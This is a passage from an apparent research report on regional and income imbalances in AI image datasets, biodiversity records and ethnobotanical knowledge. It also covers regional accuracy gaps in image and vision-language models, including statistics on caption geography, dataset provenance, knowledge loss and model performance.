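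The method uses a language model because place names can be ambiguous. Cambridge could be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo" could mean a city or an animal. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for "Chad" and found that 55 per cent of the pictures with coordinates came from the United States and only 5 per cent from Chad, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. Basu and colleagues' method reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93 on 5,000 hand-labelled captions. It did about as well on Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Yemen and Kiribati. So the low counts for poor countries are probably not just due to the model failing to recognise their towns, though Wikipedia is tidier than the average caption.

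On average across the three collections, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supply 48.0 per cent of the images whose location the method could identify. Africa supplies 3.8 per cent and South America 1.8 per cent. The table's last column gives each continent's rough share of the world's population, from United Nations estimates.

| Continent | Re-LAION2B-en | DataComp1B | CC12M | World population |
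|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 33.6% | 36.9% | 7.5% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 39.2% | 28.6% | 9% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 17.4% | 22.0% | 59% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 19% |
| South America | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 5% |

Africa's share of the located images is about a fifth of its share of the world's population, while North America's share of the images is about five times its population share. North America therefore has roughly 25 times as many located images per person as Africa. South America and Asia each have about a third as many as their populations would suggest.

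Population is a crude basis for comparison, since landlocked countries would not be expected to supply many pictures of beaches. For eight of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues could compare the Re-LAION captions with real-world figures, such as the length of a country's coastline or road network. On average, about a third of countries had less than two-thirds of the share of captions that those figures implied. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often fell short, while the United States consistently had more than its implied share.

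The number of captions that mention a country correlates strongly with its total gross domestic product (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match), but the correlation with GDP per head in Re-LAION is only 0.22. Basu and colleagues take the 0.82 to mean that wealthier countries appear more often, but having a big economy, as India does, seems to matter more than having rich inhabitants. The United States has both the largest economy and the most captions, so it may account for a good part of the 0.82 by itself.

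Each continent's share varies a great deal with the language of the captions. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share rises to 26.4 per cent, second only to Europe's 40.9 per cent. So many of the missing South American pictures are on the web, but a collection that accepts only English captions leaves them out. That would be fairly easy to fix. Africa's share does not rise in the same way. It is 2.3 per cent in Spanish and no higher than 3.8 per cent in Greek, Hindi or Japanese, the other languages in the study. However, none of these languages is widely spoken in Africa, and its share might be quite different in French, Arabic or Swahili captions.

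Another audit of captions, *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), finds mostly the same countries at the top, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan. But it ranks Iceland first in CC12M, whereas Basu and colleagues found the United States and the United Kingdom at the top. Iceland's rank is probably due to repeated content or some other quirk of how Google gathered the pages. Such a quirk could distort the count for any small country, so the continental totals are safer to use than the national ones.

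Countries that appear more often in a dataset aren't always shown in more variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its images are mostly of mountains, scenic views and bridges, while the Mexican images cover a wider range of subjects, including police and migrants.

Basu and colleagues also had Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early image generator trained on LAION's English-captioned images, produce 250 pictures of each thing in each country, and compared them with real images that had similarly short captions. The real sets were on average 2.7 times as varied. Many of the generated pictures resembled real images from the same country, but together they covered almost none of the variety in the real ones. The generated pictures of cars in India showed old, battered ones, although the real photographs showed all kinds. This problem was much less noticeable for American cars.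 The generated pictures lacked variety for every continent, including North America, so a shortage of training images can't be the whole explanation. The prompts, which gave only a thing and a country, probably contributed. The battered Indian cars are better evidence of a regional bias than the overall lack of variety is.

### Who makes the datasets

A caption can show where a picture comes from, but not who decided to collect it. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024 to the organisations that released them, and assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters. They worked by hand, following repositories and papers back to the original source. Most of their text datasets are the kind developers use to refine a language model after its main training.

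Organisations in Africa and South America account for less than 0.2 per cent of the text, measured in tokens (pieces of words), and less than 0.2 per cent of the speech and of the video, measured in hours. North American and European organisations account for 93 per cent of the text, 61 per cent of the speech and 60 per cent of the video. Asian organisations account for 39 per cent of the speech, but most of that comes from a single collection, YODAS.

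Longpre and colleagues summarise the concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when every country holds the same amount, and approaches 1 as one country comes to hold everything. One way to calculate it is to add up the differences between all pairs of countries, counting each pair in both directions, and divide by a figure that adjusts for the number of countries, *n*:

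Gini = sum of differences ÷ (2 × *n*² × average share)

Suppose that five countries hold 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1 per cent of the data. The largest share differs from each of the other four by 95, and those four are equal, so the sum is 2 × 4 × 95 = 760. The average share is 20, so the divisor is 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000, and the coefficient is 0.76. If one country held everything, the sum would be 800 and the coefficient 0.8. This is the maximum for five countries, since the maximum for *n* countries is (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*. A coefficient of 0.76 therefore means that the data are distributed almost as unequally as possible among five countries.

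The coefficients for dataset creators are 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. The text datasets come from 60 countries, which would put the maximum possible coefficient at about 0.98. Because the maximum depends on the number of countries, video's lower coefficient does not show that it is shared more evenly than the data in the five-country example. Including countries that hold nothing also raises the coefficient. Adding five of them to the example raises it from 0.76 to 0.88, though no country's holdings have changed. The coefficient also doesn't show which countries hold the most, so it would stay the same if Nigeria and the United States swapped holdings.

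The Gini coefficient is useful for tracking one kind of count over time. Longpre and colleagues found no significant change in the coefficients since 2013, even though the number of countries that release datasets has risen every year. The new countries contribute little, and the large producers have grown as well.

Because the audit assigns data by headquarters, if a Californian company paid people in Accra to record themselves speaking Twi, the hours would count as American. The figure of under 0.2 per cent therefore means that African organisations released almost none of the recordings, not that Africans are almost absent from them. The organisation that releases a dataset usually decides what goes into it. The audit also leaves out private datasets and all image collections. Africa's 3.8 per cent of located captions comes from different data, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable,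 but they suggest that Africa appears in other people's datasets far more often than it produces its own.

### Records of plants and animals

Among the kinds of data that have been counted globally, the closest to knowledge of plants is the record of a species at a place and date. The app and website iNaturalist has over 200 million of these records. Someone uploads a photograph or a sound, and other users suggest what it is. Once more than two-thirds of them agree on the species and the record passes some other checks, it can go on to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), the largest public store of such records. Researchers also use iNaturalist's pictures to train image classifiers.

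*iNaturalist accelerates biodiversity research* (Mason, Mesaglio and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55.9 per cent of iNaturalist's observations come from North America, including 45.4 per cent from the United States. This distribution is at least as uneven as that of the captions. A rival platform, Observation.org, gets 97 per cent of its records from Europe.

GBIF combines records from these platforms, museum collections and scientific surveys, and held 3.1 billion records in July 2025. In *Understanding the adequacy and representativeness of species distribution data*, Hughes, Demirel and colleagues divided the world into squares five kilometres across and checked how many contained at least one record.

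| Region | Land with any record, 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearctic (most of North America) | 44% | 66% |
| Australasia | 53% | 65% |
| Indomalaya (South and Southeast Asia) | 13% | 47% |
| Afrotropics (mainly sub-Saharan Africa) | 19% | 37% |

A square needs only one record to count as having data. Of the squares that do, 28 per cent have exactly one record and three-quarters have fewer than 50. Birds make up 64 per cent of all records, most of them from the birdwatching platform eBird. *Global impact of the COVID-19 lockdown on biodiversity data collection* reports that eBird supplies the vast majority of GBIF's records in many developing countries, but less than 5 per cent in countries such as Denmark, France and Sweden, where other national platforms are popular. A square in rural Cameroon could therefore have 40 records but none for plants.

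Still, coverage has improved, and in Indomalaya it has more than tripled. South Korea went from 26 per cent to almost complete coverage in ten years, partly because national institutes digitised their existing records. In a separate plant database, Benin stands out for its coverage because of national surveys. Such gaps close when someone funds the work. However, the gap between Africa and North America has widened slightly, from 25 percentage points in 2015 to 29 in 2025.

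Kozak, Erkinaro and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Data Collection Approaches for Citizen Science in Biodiversity Research*, found that the number of iNaturalist observations in a country correlates strongly (above 0.7) with the number of species there, and only weakly (below 0.5) with income per head, schooling or life expectancy. They conclude that biodiversity matters more than development. Their figures are country totals, compared two at a time, so they can't separate the effect of having many species from the effect of being a big country. But the weak link with income per head matches what Basu and colleagues found for captions. Neither count supports the idea that countries with richer people have more data. The north-south divide describes the totals fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how much data any one country has.

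Beery, in *People-Centric AI for Conserving Biodiversity*, a chapter for the United Nations Development Programme, traces the imbalance partly to colonial-era collecting, which favoured species that were easy to reach or worth money. European and North American institutions still own and manage many of the datasets about poorer countries. GBIF is unusual in making this visible, as its *Global data trends* charts records published in the country where the species occurred separately from those published abroad.

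### What a count leaves out

All the percentages for captions describe a minority of the images, because between 55 and 58 per cent of the captions that Basu and colleagues examined name no identifiable place. That share varies with the subject, and in Re-LAION it is 20 per cent for flags and 83 per cent for kitchens. The unplaced images might come from a different mix of places, but even if 19 per cent of them came from Africa, matching its share of the world's population, Africa's share of all the images would be only about 12 per cent. Africa's true share could also be lower than 3.8 per cent, if Americans who write for other Americans often leave out where they are.

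A picture's coordinates don't show whether a local or a foreigner took it. Naggita and colleagues took 2,000 Flickr pictures from each of eight countries and compared the coordinates with where the photographers said they lived. For every picture by a local, there were about 2.7 by foreigners in Sierra Leone, 4.4 in Djibouti and only 0.7 in Switzerland. In the full set of pictures, foreigners outnumbered locals in Switzerland too, but by far less than in Sierra Leone. Self-reported addresses are unreliable, and an emigrant visiting home would count as a foreigner. Visitors tend to photograph what they can see from a road or a hotel. About 90 per cent of the African pictures showed public places and 78 per cent were taken outdoors. The European proportions were nearly the same, but Switzerland had 18 times as many geotagged pictures as Sierra Leone, with about the same population, so the data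 include far more indoor pictures from Switzerland.

Country totals are even less informative about whose knowledge a dataset contains. Kozak and colleagues used Facebook groups, newspapers and conversations to ask the public in two regions of Ukraine where marmots lived. People reported 95 places, 40 of them new to the researchers. Three online databases, including GBIF and iNaturalist, had listed 23 before the study began. Personal interviews brought in 43 of the 95, more than any other method. Audits of online data cannot count people who stay off digital platforms. Kozak and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many people with detailed local knowledge stay off them because of poor connections, unfamiliarity or their own beliefs.

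More pictures from a country would not necessarily capture what its people know. A photograph of a sugar palm taken in Indonesia adds one to the country's total whether or not the caption explains when to tap the tree.

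## Field studies of local knowledge: extent, loss and accuracy

Ethnobotanists have estimated how much local knowledge exists in a few regions by reviewing what earlier fieldworkers wrote down. Counts of pictures and species records can't provide this estimate. Ethnobotanists have also studied whether people are losing this knowledge, and ecologists have compared some of it with their own surveys.

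### Plant uses recorded in only one language

Dennison's figure, that over 75 per cent of 12,495 medicinal plant uses were known in only one language, comes from a 2021 study by Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte. According to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*, they compiled the uses of 3,597 plants among speakers of 236 Indigenous languages. They then used Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, and the IUCN Red List to check which languages and plants were threatened. Threatened languages accounted for over 86 per cent of the single-language uses in North America and northwest Amazonia, and for 31 per cent in New Guinea. Fewer than 5 per cent of the plant species were threatened, so in many places the knowledge will probably disappear before the plants do.

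A remedy described as "known in one language" has only been recorded in one language. If a neighbouring people has the same remedy, it still counts as unique until somebody asks them. The lists in *Ethnobotanical inventory of medicinal plants used by Cashinahua (Huni Kuin) herbalists* suggest that this matters a good deal. Fieldwork with Huni Kuin herbalists in Peru recorded 358 medicinal species, while an earlier study of the same people across the border in Brazil recorded 83. Only 36 species were on both lists, or 8.9 per cent of all the species on either. The overlap with three other Amazonian peoples was not much lower, at 4.5 to 6.2 per cent. The two Huni Kuin groups may use different plants, but at least the shorter list is probably incomplete.

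Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026), in *The forest of knowledge under global change*, extended the work to all of Amazonia and to uses other than medicine. They collected 90,536 reports of plant use from 700 publications, the oldest from 1504. People have used at least 5,796 native species, including 36 per cent of the region's known seed plants, and 74 per cent of the uses each belong to a single culture. That percentage depends partly on how the researchers define a use. They count each part of a plant separately, so if one people treats a rash with a tree's leaves and another treats it with the bark, each use counts as unique to one culture.

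The Amazonian literature is also very uneven. About half of the region's 400 or so Indigenous groups do not appear in any of the 700 publications, so a model trained on all of that literature would have no data from those groups. Five groups account for 47 per cent of the reports. Ecuador has almost twice as many reports as Brazil. There are nearly three times as many reports of medicinal uses as of food uses, which Cámara-Leret and colleagues attribute to a bias in the research.

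The estimated size of the threat depends on which of two language catalogues is used, Glottolog or Ethnologue. Glottolog classes 97 per cent of the Amazonian languages in the sample as threatened, while Ethnologue classes 56 per cent that way. By Glottolog's count, 99 per cent of the single-culture uses belong exclusively to threatened languages, compared with 60 per cent by Ethnologue's. The 2021 study's figure of 86 per cent relied on Glottolog, so it may be too high. Cámara-Leret and colleagues estimate that the recorded knowledge of Amazonian plants would shrink by 26 per cent if the languages Ethnologue lists as threatened died out, and by 61 per cent if the many reports that name no language also came from threatened ones.

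Both estimates assume that knowledge is lost when its language dies. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* offers some support for this, finding that students who spoke their Indigenous language better also knew more about birds and plant uses. But people can lose the knowledge and keep the language. *When minority language persistence is not enough* (2026) describes a decline in foraging knowledge in Alpine communities that still speak German or Ladin. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* (2026) found that people in villages in southern Italy first stopped gathering a plant, then forgot how to prepare it, and only later lost its name. Preserving a language may therefore preserve the names of plants but not the skills to gather and prepare them.

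### Conservation research outside English

Scientists also publish useful findings that English-language collections leave out. *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016) found that 35.6 per cent of 75,513 documents on biodiversity conservation from 2014 were not in English. That count does not show whether those documents add anything to what English papers already report.

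Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021), in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages other than English for studies that tested whether a conservation measure works. They found 1,234, which they set beside 4,412 in English. To compare locations, they divided the world into two-degree squares, about 220 kilometres across at the equator.

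| Coverage | Added by non-English studies | Increase over English alone |
|---|---|---|
| Map squares with at least one study | 238 | 25% |
| Bird species | 217 | 32% |
| Mammal species | 64 | 9% |
| Amphibian species | 9 | 5% |

The additional evidence is often weaker. Studies in ten of the 16 languages were more likely than those in English to use less reliable designs, such as measuring a site only after the work on it, without any comparison. Studies in Spanish and Portuguese were about as strong as those in English. The number of relevant studies is growing in six languages, including Portuguese and Russian, so the additional evidence includes new research as well as older papers.

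These are mostly major written languages, and a peer-reviewed paper in Japanese is not local ecological knowledge. But Amano and colleagues point out that local conservation workers often prefer to publish in their first language. A developer who collects only English text leaves out their results, much as English-only image collections leave out South American pictures with Spanish captions. Both gaps would be fairly easy to close, but covering languages that people rarely write would take fieldwork.

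### Are people losing it?

Researchers usually look for a decline in local knowledge by comparing old and young people. For *Cultural Erosion of Balinese Indigenous Knowledge of Food and Nutraceutical Plants*, Sujarwo, Arinasa and colleagues interviewed 50 people aged 14 to 78 in 13 traditional Balinese villages in 2013. ("Nutraceutical" plants are ones that people eat or drink for their health.) Together, the interviewees knew 149 plants, but the average person knew about 29. People aged 46 and over knew more plants and more uses than younger people did. Income, schooling and occupation made no significant difference. The villagers' explanation for the age gap was that old people had once needed this knowledge to survive, while the young find little practical use for it.

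The sample is too small to say much about any one village. Only 15 of the 50 people were 45 or younger, so in most villages a single person represented the younger generation. Only five were women, and Sujarwo and colleagues suggest that some women were reluctant to talk to a male interviewer. They think women may know as much as men or more, since women usually prepare the food.

In villages where more people used the internet or smartphones, knowledge of plant uses tended to be less varied. Sujarwo and colleagues take phone use as a sign of wider social change, not as the cause. There were clear exceptions, such as Tigawasa, which was among the villages with the most users, at 40 per cent, yet its people knew 55 plants, more than in any other village. A follow-up study, *Sharing Ethnobotanical Knowledge in Traditional Villages* (Caneva, Traversetti and colleagues, 2017), found a core of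 widely shared plants and others that only small, isolated communities knew. A dataset made in one or two Balinese villages could easily miss the second group.

Age differences in knowledge do not prove that knowledge is declining. Someone of 60 has had 40 more years to learn than someone of 20, so older people would know more even if every generation eventually learned the same amount. *Indigenous uses of wild and tended plant biodiversity maintain ecosystem services* reports that in lowland Nepal, people under 40 named an average of 8.64 useful plants and older people 10.35. Learning over a lifetime could explain a gap of that size just as well as loss could.

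Paniagua Zambrana, Bussmann and colleagues (2017), in *Traditional knowledge hiding in plain sight*, expected to find that the Chácobo of northern Bolivia had lost most of their traditional plant knowledge after decades of missionary influence. They trained ten Chácobo to interview 301 people, nearly the whole adult population, mostly in their own language. The interviews covered 331 useful species and did not support the expected loss. Age had no significant effect on which plants or uses people reported. However, only older people could make the traditional tools that most people could name, and younger people often knew a medicinal plant's name and use without being sure which plant it was. The researchers used local interviewers to avoid the influence of outsiders, and some earlier reports of loss may partly reflect what people were willing to tell a foreigner.

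Repeating the same questions years later gives much better evidence. For *Evidence of traditional knowledge loss among a contemporary indigenous society* (2013), Reyes-García, Guèze and colleagues surveyed a total of 1,151 Tsimane', another people of lowland Bolivia, in 2000 and 2009. The number of plant uses that adults reported fell by 9 per cent among women and by 26 per cent among people living near towns, or roughly 1 to 3 per cent a year. So knowledge can be lost fairly fast, even though no loss showed up among the Chácobo. Because the Tsimane' figures predate chatbots, they are a useful baseline for testing Dennison's worry that AI speeds up the loss.

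*Global trends of local ecological knowledge and future implications* found that 77 per cent of the papers it reviewed described loss of this knowledge and 15 per cent described persistence. These percentages probably overstate the loss, because researchers who worry about it choose places where they expect to find it, and many compare age groups.

Fang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the complex processes of local ecological knowledge loss or retention worldwide*, tried to do more than count losses. Their dataset, *Local ecological knowledge systems worldwide follow distinct pathways of change* (2026), covers 473 case studies. For each case, they recorded separately what had happened to factual knowledge, uses, management, values, identity and beliefs about the world. They also recorded the order of events reported by the original researchers, using a list of 33 pressures (such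 as formal schooling, migration and the loss of a language) and six sources of resistance (such as community action and continued dependence on a plant).

A program then searched these sequences for rules. For example, if 40 cases mention schooling followed by a loss of interest, and people's factual knowledge declined in 30 of them, the rule "schooling and lost interest lead to decline" holds in 75 per cent of those cases. Fang and colleagues kept a rule only if it held in at least 70 per cent of cases and the lower end of its margin of error was at least 50 per cent. A rule that held in three of only four cases would pass the first test but fail the second. The method finds explanations that researchers often give, which are not necessarily the real causes, so it would find a rule about schools if ethnobotanists habitually blamed them.

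Fang and colleagues conclude that top-down government, markets and demands for scientific validation often speed up the loss of local knowledge. They also found many communities that reorganised their practices, combined old knowledge with new, or deliberately revived practices they had abandoned. Such changes can look like loss when researchers compare current practices with an old list. *Keeping their own and integrating the other* reports that some people in South Waziristan, Pakistan, had given up home remedies because they could now see a doctor, but it also suggests that some of the remedies still in use had come from elsewhere. A survey that only checked whether people still knew their grandparents' remedies would record the abandoned remedies but miss the adopted ones.

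### Comparing local knowledge with surveys

Ecologists can check what people say about how common an animal is by counting it themselves. In *Congruence of local ecological knowledge (LEK)-based methods and line-transect surveys* (2022), Braga-Pereira, Morcatty and colleagues did this for 91 species of mammals, birds and tortoises at 18 sites in the Amazon. They interviewed 291 local people about how abundant each species was and compared the answers with line transects, in which observers walk a set route and count the animals they see. The observers covered 9,221 kilometres of trail in daylight.

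The two measures of abundance agreed significantly for species that are active by day and species that people hunt. They agreed for both large and small animals, and in both flooded and unflooded forest. They did not agree significantly for nocturnal species or species that nobody hunts.

Some of this disagreement is not evidence against the local people, because a daytime walk is a poor way to count nocturnal animals. At one or more sites, the observers never saw about 40 per cent of the species, including many that local people described as fairly common. Camera traps, which photograph passing animals day and night, would be a fairer test. The interviews are harder to defend on species that people don't hunt, because people have less reason to pay attention to them.

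Anadón, Giménez and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation of Local Ecological Knowledge as a Method for Collecting Extensive Data on Animal Abundance*, found that shepherds in southeastern Spain gave estimates of the abundance of a tortoise species that closely matched those from transects. The shepherds also reported tortoises where they were too scarce for the transects to detect, and interviewing the shepherds cost about a hundredth as much as the transects.

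People seem to be less reliable about change over time. For *Perceptions of trends in Seychelles artisanal trap fisheries*, Daw, Robinson and Graham (2011) asked fishers how their catches had changed over ten years and compared their answers with landing records and divers' counts. The fishers' estimates of their current catch per trap were about right, but they described a steeper decline than the landing records showed. The divers' counts differed from site to site and did not show which was correct. The fishers may have misremembered, or they may have been right if better equipment and more effort had kept landings up while fish became scarcer.

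Communities can also forget quickly. Turvey, Barrett and colleagues (2010) interviewed fishers along the Yangtze for *Rapidly Shifting Baselines in Yangtze Fishing Communities and Local Memory of Extinct Species*. More than 70 per cent of those under 40 had never heard of the Chinese paddlefish, one of the world's largest freshwater fish, which had become very rare since the 1970s. Ecologists call this a shifting baseline, because each generation takes the conditions it grew up with as normal. But *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (2026), a small study in northeastern Brazil, found that old and young people had similar views of which plants were available, even though the forest was degraded.

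Some local claims are wrong, and they can be dangerous. People in many countries have used birthworts (*Aristolochia*) as medicine for centuries, yet the plants contain acids that destroy the kidneys and cause cancer. The harm often appears years after someone takes the remedy, so a healer would have had little chance of linking the two. Many more remedies have not been proven or disproven because nobody has paid for the tests. People may also have reasons to mislead an interviewer. A hunter may keep quiet about a protected species, and a farmer who hopes for compensation may exaggerate the number of elephants.

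Scientists make mistakes too, and local people have sometimes caught them. In the 1970s, biologists counted bowhead whales off northern Alaska by watching the channels of open water in the sea ice. Their low estimate led the International Whaling Commission to ban the hunt. Iñupiat whalers objected that many whales swim under the ice or farther offshore, where the counters could not see them. *Using Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Science* (Huntington 2000) reports that later surveys accounted for these whales, using underwater microphones among other methods, and produced much higher estimates. If the biologists' first count had been the ground truth for a dataset, the whalers' correct answers would have been scored as errors.

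### What a dataset can check

These comparisons give dataset-makers some idea of which local knowledge to trust. People are most reliable about things they see often and depend on, and whose effects they notice soon. They are less reliable about species they ignore, trends over many years and harm that takes years to appear. Most of the comparisons concern animals. Ethnobotanists can collect a specimen to check which species a plant name refers to, but they seldom test whether the plant works as a remedy.

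What they often measure instead is agreement. Paniagua Zambrana and colleagues used a common formula for this, the informant consensus factor:

consensus = (number of reports − number of species) ÷ (number of reports − 1)

If 100 reports of stomach remedies name only ten species, the consensus is (100 − 10) ÷ (100 − 1), or 0.91. If every report names a different species, the consensus is 0. Averages for the Chácobo ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, depending on age and sex. A high value is a sensible check on labels because it makes it unlikely that one person misspoke or made something up. It cannot show that a remedy is safe, since a whole village may agree on a toxic plant such as birthwort.

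Only the community can say whether a grove is sacred, who may harvest a tree or what a plant means in a ceremony. Researchers cannot use a survey to check the answers, and even local experts looking at the same plot may disagree. If dataset-makers kept only what a scientist could confirm, they would be as selective as the wildlife managers Nadasdy observed in the Yukon.

A correct record can also become misleading as practices change. *Wild food knowledge beyond documentation* (2026), an overview of recent research, warns that it is hard to tell from a single survey what people still do and what they only remember. It also finds that knowledge lasts best where people still gather plants for food, work or trade, which supports the view that knowledge depends on use. Cámara-Leret and colleagues acknowledge that their Amazonian database does not separate current uses from historical ones. A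 model trained on it could describe a practice that ended in the 19th century as current.

The reason people stop using a plant also matters. *Wild Food and Medicinal Plant Knowledge Amidst Biocultural and Linguistic Rarefaction* (2026) reports that people in some Walser villages in the Italian Alps, which have their own Germanic dialect, no longer pick bilberries. They still know how, but they said the plant had become almost impossible to find because of the changing climate and growing numbers of wild animals. A dataset that records only "used" or "not used" would not distinguish the bilberry from a plant that everyone has forgotten.

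Fieldworkers could avoid much of this confusion by dating every record and also asking when the person last used the plant, who taught them, and whether it still grows nearby. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* suggests that future surveys also count the plants that people can still name but no longer use. Such details would help later researchers. *Searching for a ghost?!* (2026), a study on the Mediterranean islands of Gozo and Kasos, had no earlier survey for comparison and had to infer the decline largely from what old people said about their lives.

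## Tests of image and mapping models by region

Most tests of a model give a single average, which can hide a large gap between regions. Suppose that 96 per cent of the test images come from rich countries and 4 per cent from poor ones, which is close to Africa's 3.8 per cent share of the captioned images that researchers could locate. If a model gets 95 per cent of the rich-country images right and 70 per cent of the poor-country ones, its overall accuracy is 0.96 × 95 + 0.04 × 70 = 94 per cent. If the two groups count equally, it is only 82.5 per cent.

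The average also affects what developers work on. In this example, a ten-point gain on the poor-country images would raise the overall score by 0.4 points, less than the 0.48 points from a half-point gain on the rich-country images. A team that tunes its model for the average therefore benefits more from the rich-country improvement, which is probably also easier to achieve.

### Household objects, 2019 to 2023

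In 2017, Shankar and colleagues found signs of a regional gap using a few labels such as "bridegroom". DeVries, Misra and colleagues measured the gap for 117 kinds of household item in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that also records each family's monthly income. They tested commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a sixth system trained on public data. They counted an answer as correct if human checkers thought that any of the system's top five guesses matched the label.

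All six systems did worse on pictures from poorer homes, with accuracy about 10 per cent lower for families with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six mistook soap in a Nepalese home for food, and Microsoft's system returned "cheese" and "bread". Accuracy rose with income even among the 2,221 pictures from India, so differences between countries don't fully explain the gap.

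Some of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes names a thing by its purpose, so a picture labelled "refrigerator" can show a pot that a family uses to keep food cool. A system that correctly answers "pot" is then wrong according to the label. The checkers all lived in the United States, though DeVries and colleagues thought this made very little difference.

*GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) avoided some of these problems by paying more than 4,500 people to take new photographs of 40 kinds of object. The project collected 61,940 images, spread fairly evenly over six regions. CLIP, a widely used model that learns from captioned web images, recognised 85.8 per cent of the European pictures and 78.7 per cent of the African ones. Gaps between regions were much wider for some objects. CLIP recognised over 88 per cent of European fences but only 60 per cent of African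 ones, and 95 per cent of stoves in the Americas but 67 per cent in East Asia.

For a while, progress in object recognition seemed to widen the performance gaps between regions. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that advances on ImageNet brought 2.5 times as much improvement on standard tests as on pictures from around the world. The best models of the time had regional gaps nearly three times as large as those of earlier models.

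### Has the gap narrowed?

Meta's researchers scored three image models on Dollar Street in the same way, which allows the most useful comparison over time. *DINOv2* (2023) reports scores for DINOv2 and for SEERv2, which came out a year earlier, and *DINOv3* (2025) adds scores for DINOv3. The scoring method, from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), computes accuracy by household and sorts households into three income groups. The gap and the ratio in this table are calculated from the published scores.

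| Model | Accuracy, low income | Accuracy, high income | Gap in points | Low-income error rate ÷ high-income error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 | 3.3 |

The gap between rich and poor households has narrowed in absolute terms, from about 27 points to 21, but not in relative terms. The error rate fell by about a quarter for poor households and by about a third for rich ones, so a picture from a poor home is still roughly three times as likely to be misread as one from a rich home. Europe's lead over Africa also shrank, from 19.7 points to 14.0, but the African error rate went from 2.4 times the European one to 2.5 times.

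Both measures are reasonable. A user in a poor household now gets about 30 wrong answers in 100 instead of 40, which is an improvement regardless of the results for other households. The ratio is more useful for judging whether developers are serving both groups equally well. The small changes in the ratio from DINOv2 to DINOv3 mean little, because the test has only 289 households.

*STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how models perform on unfamiliar images, reports a less encouraging result. On a smaller set of 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, better models gained more points on richer homes than on poorer ones, so even the absolute gap would grow as models improve. The families pictured had between $210 and $1,841 a month, which leaves out the very poorest, and the paper compared many kinds of model rather than three successive ones.

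### Does more data close it?

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether the gap closes as training sets grow. They trained models of three sizes on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion captioned web images. Each model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, with the smaller collections repeated, so the comparison shows the effect of more varied data rather than longer training.

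On GeoDE, the regional gap in the largest model shrank from 3.6 points to 3.0 and then to 2.7. The income gap on Dollar Street hardly changed, staying between 29 and 33 points in nearly every case. In the middle-sized model it rose slightly, from 29.7 to 30.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data reduces disparity, but their figures support that much better for regions than for incomes.

The results on GeoDE and Dollar Street probably differ because of who took part. GeoDE's photographers all had smartphones and did paid online work, and they were told to photograph a well-lit object that filled at least a quarter of the picture. Its African pictures come mostly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Dollar Street includes families who live on about $27 a month. A model can therefore do nearly as well on pictures from Lagos as on pictures from Madrid and still fail on pictures from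 a village kitchen, which is closer to where most local ecological knowledge is used.

More data did help with another task, guessing where a picture was taken. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent when one model was trained on 100 billion different images instead of 10 billion. Wang and colleagues count this as a gain in cultural diversity. The gain is limited, because a model can learn to associate a certain kind of stove with Burundi without learning to identify it as a stove.

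How developers select training data also affects performance. A common filter uses CLIP to keep only images that closely match their captions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this filter improved performance on standard western benchmarks but worsened it on culturally diverse ones. Increasing the share of seven rarer languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Māori, had the opposite effect, and reduced accuracy only slightly in the more common languages. Developers can do this with existing web data by choosing what to keep and how often to repeat it.

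### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

The models above mostly match pictures with names. People now also ask chatbots about pictures, but regional tests of chatbots are smaller and less systematic.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes a test of three leading commercial models with questions written for particular places and languages. When shown a picture of camphor cubes and asked in Tamil whether they were safe to eat, all three models mistook them for sugar. Camphor is poisonous, and many Indian households burn it in worship. The shared mistake suggests that the models' training data have the same gap. But the example comes from a list of failures chosen to illustrate recurring problems, with one answer per model, so it can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are.

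*Polytropos* (2026) gives regional scores for museum objects, though these are quite different from plants. Automatic answers named an object's culture correctly 80 per cent of the time for East Asia, 55 per cent for Europe and 25 per cent for the Americas. Given the sample sizes, the figure for the Americas could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 33 per cent, but the difference from East Asia is far too large to be chance. Europe scored lower than East Asia, so not every gap favours the West.

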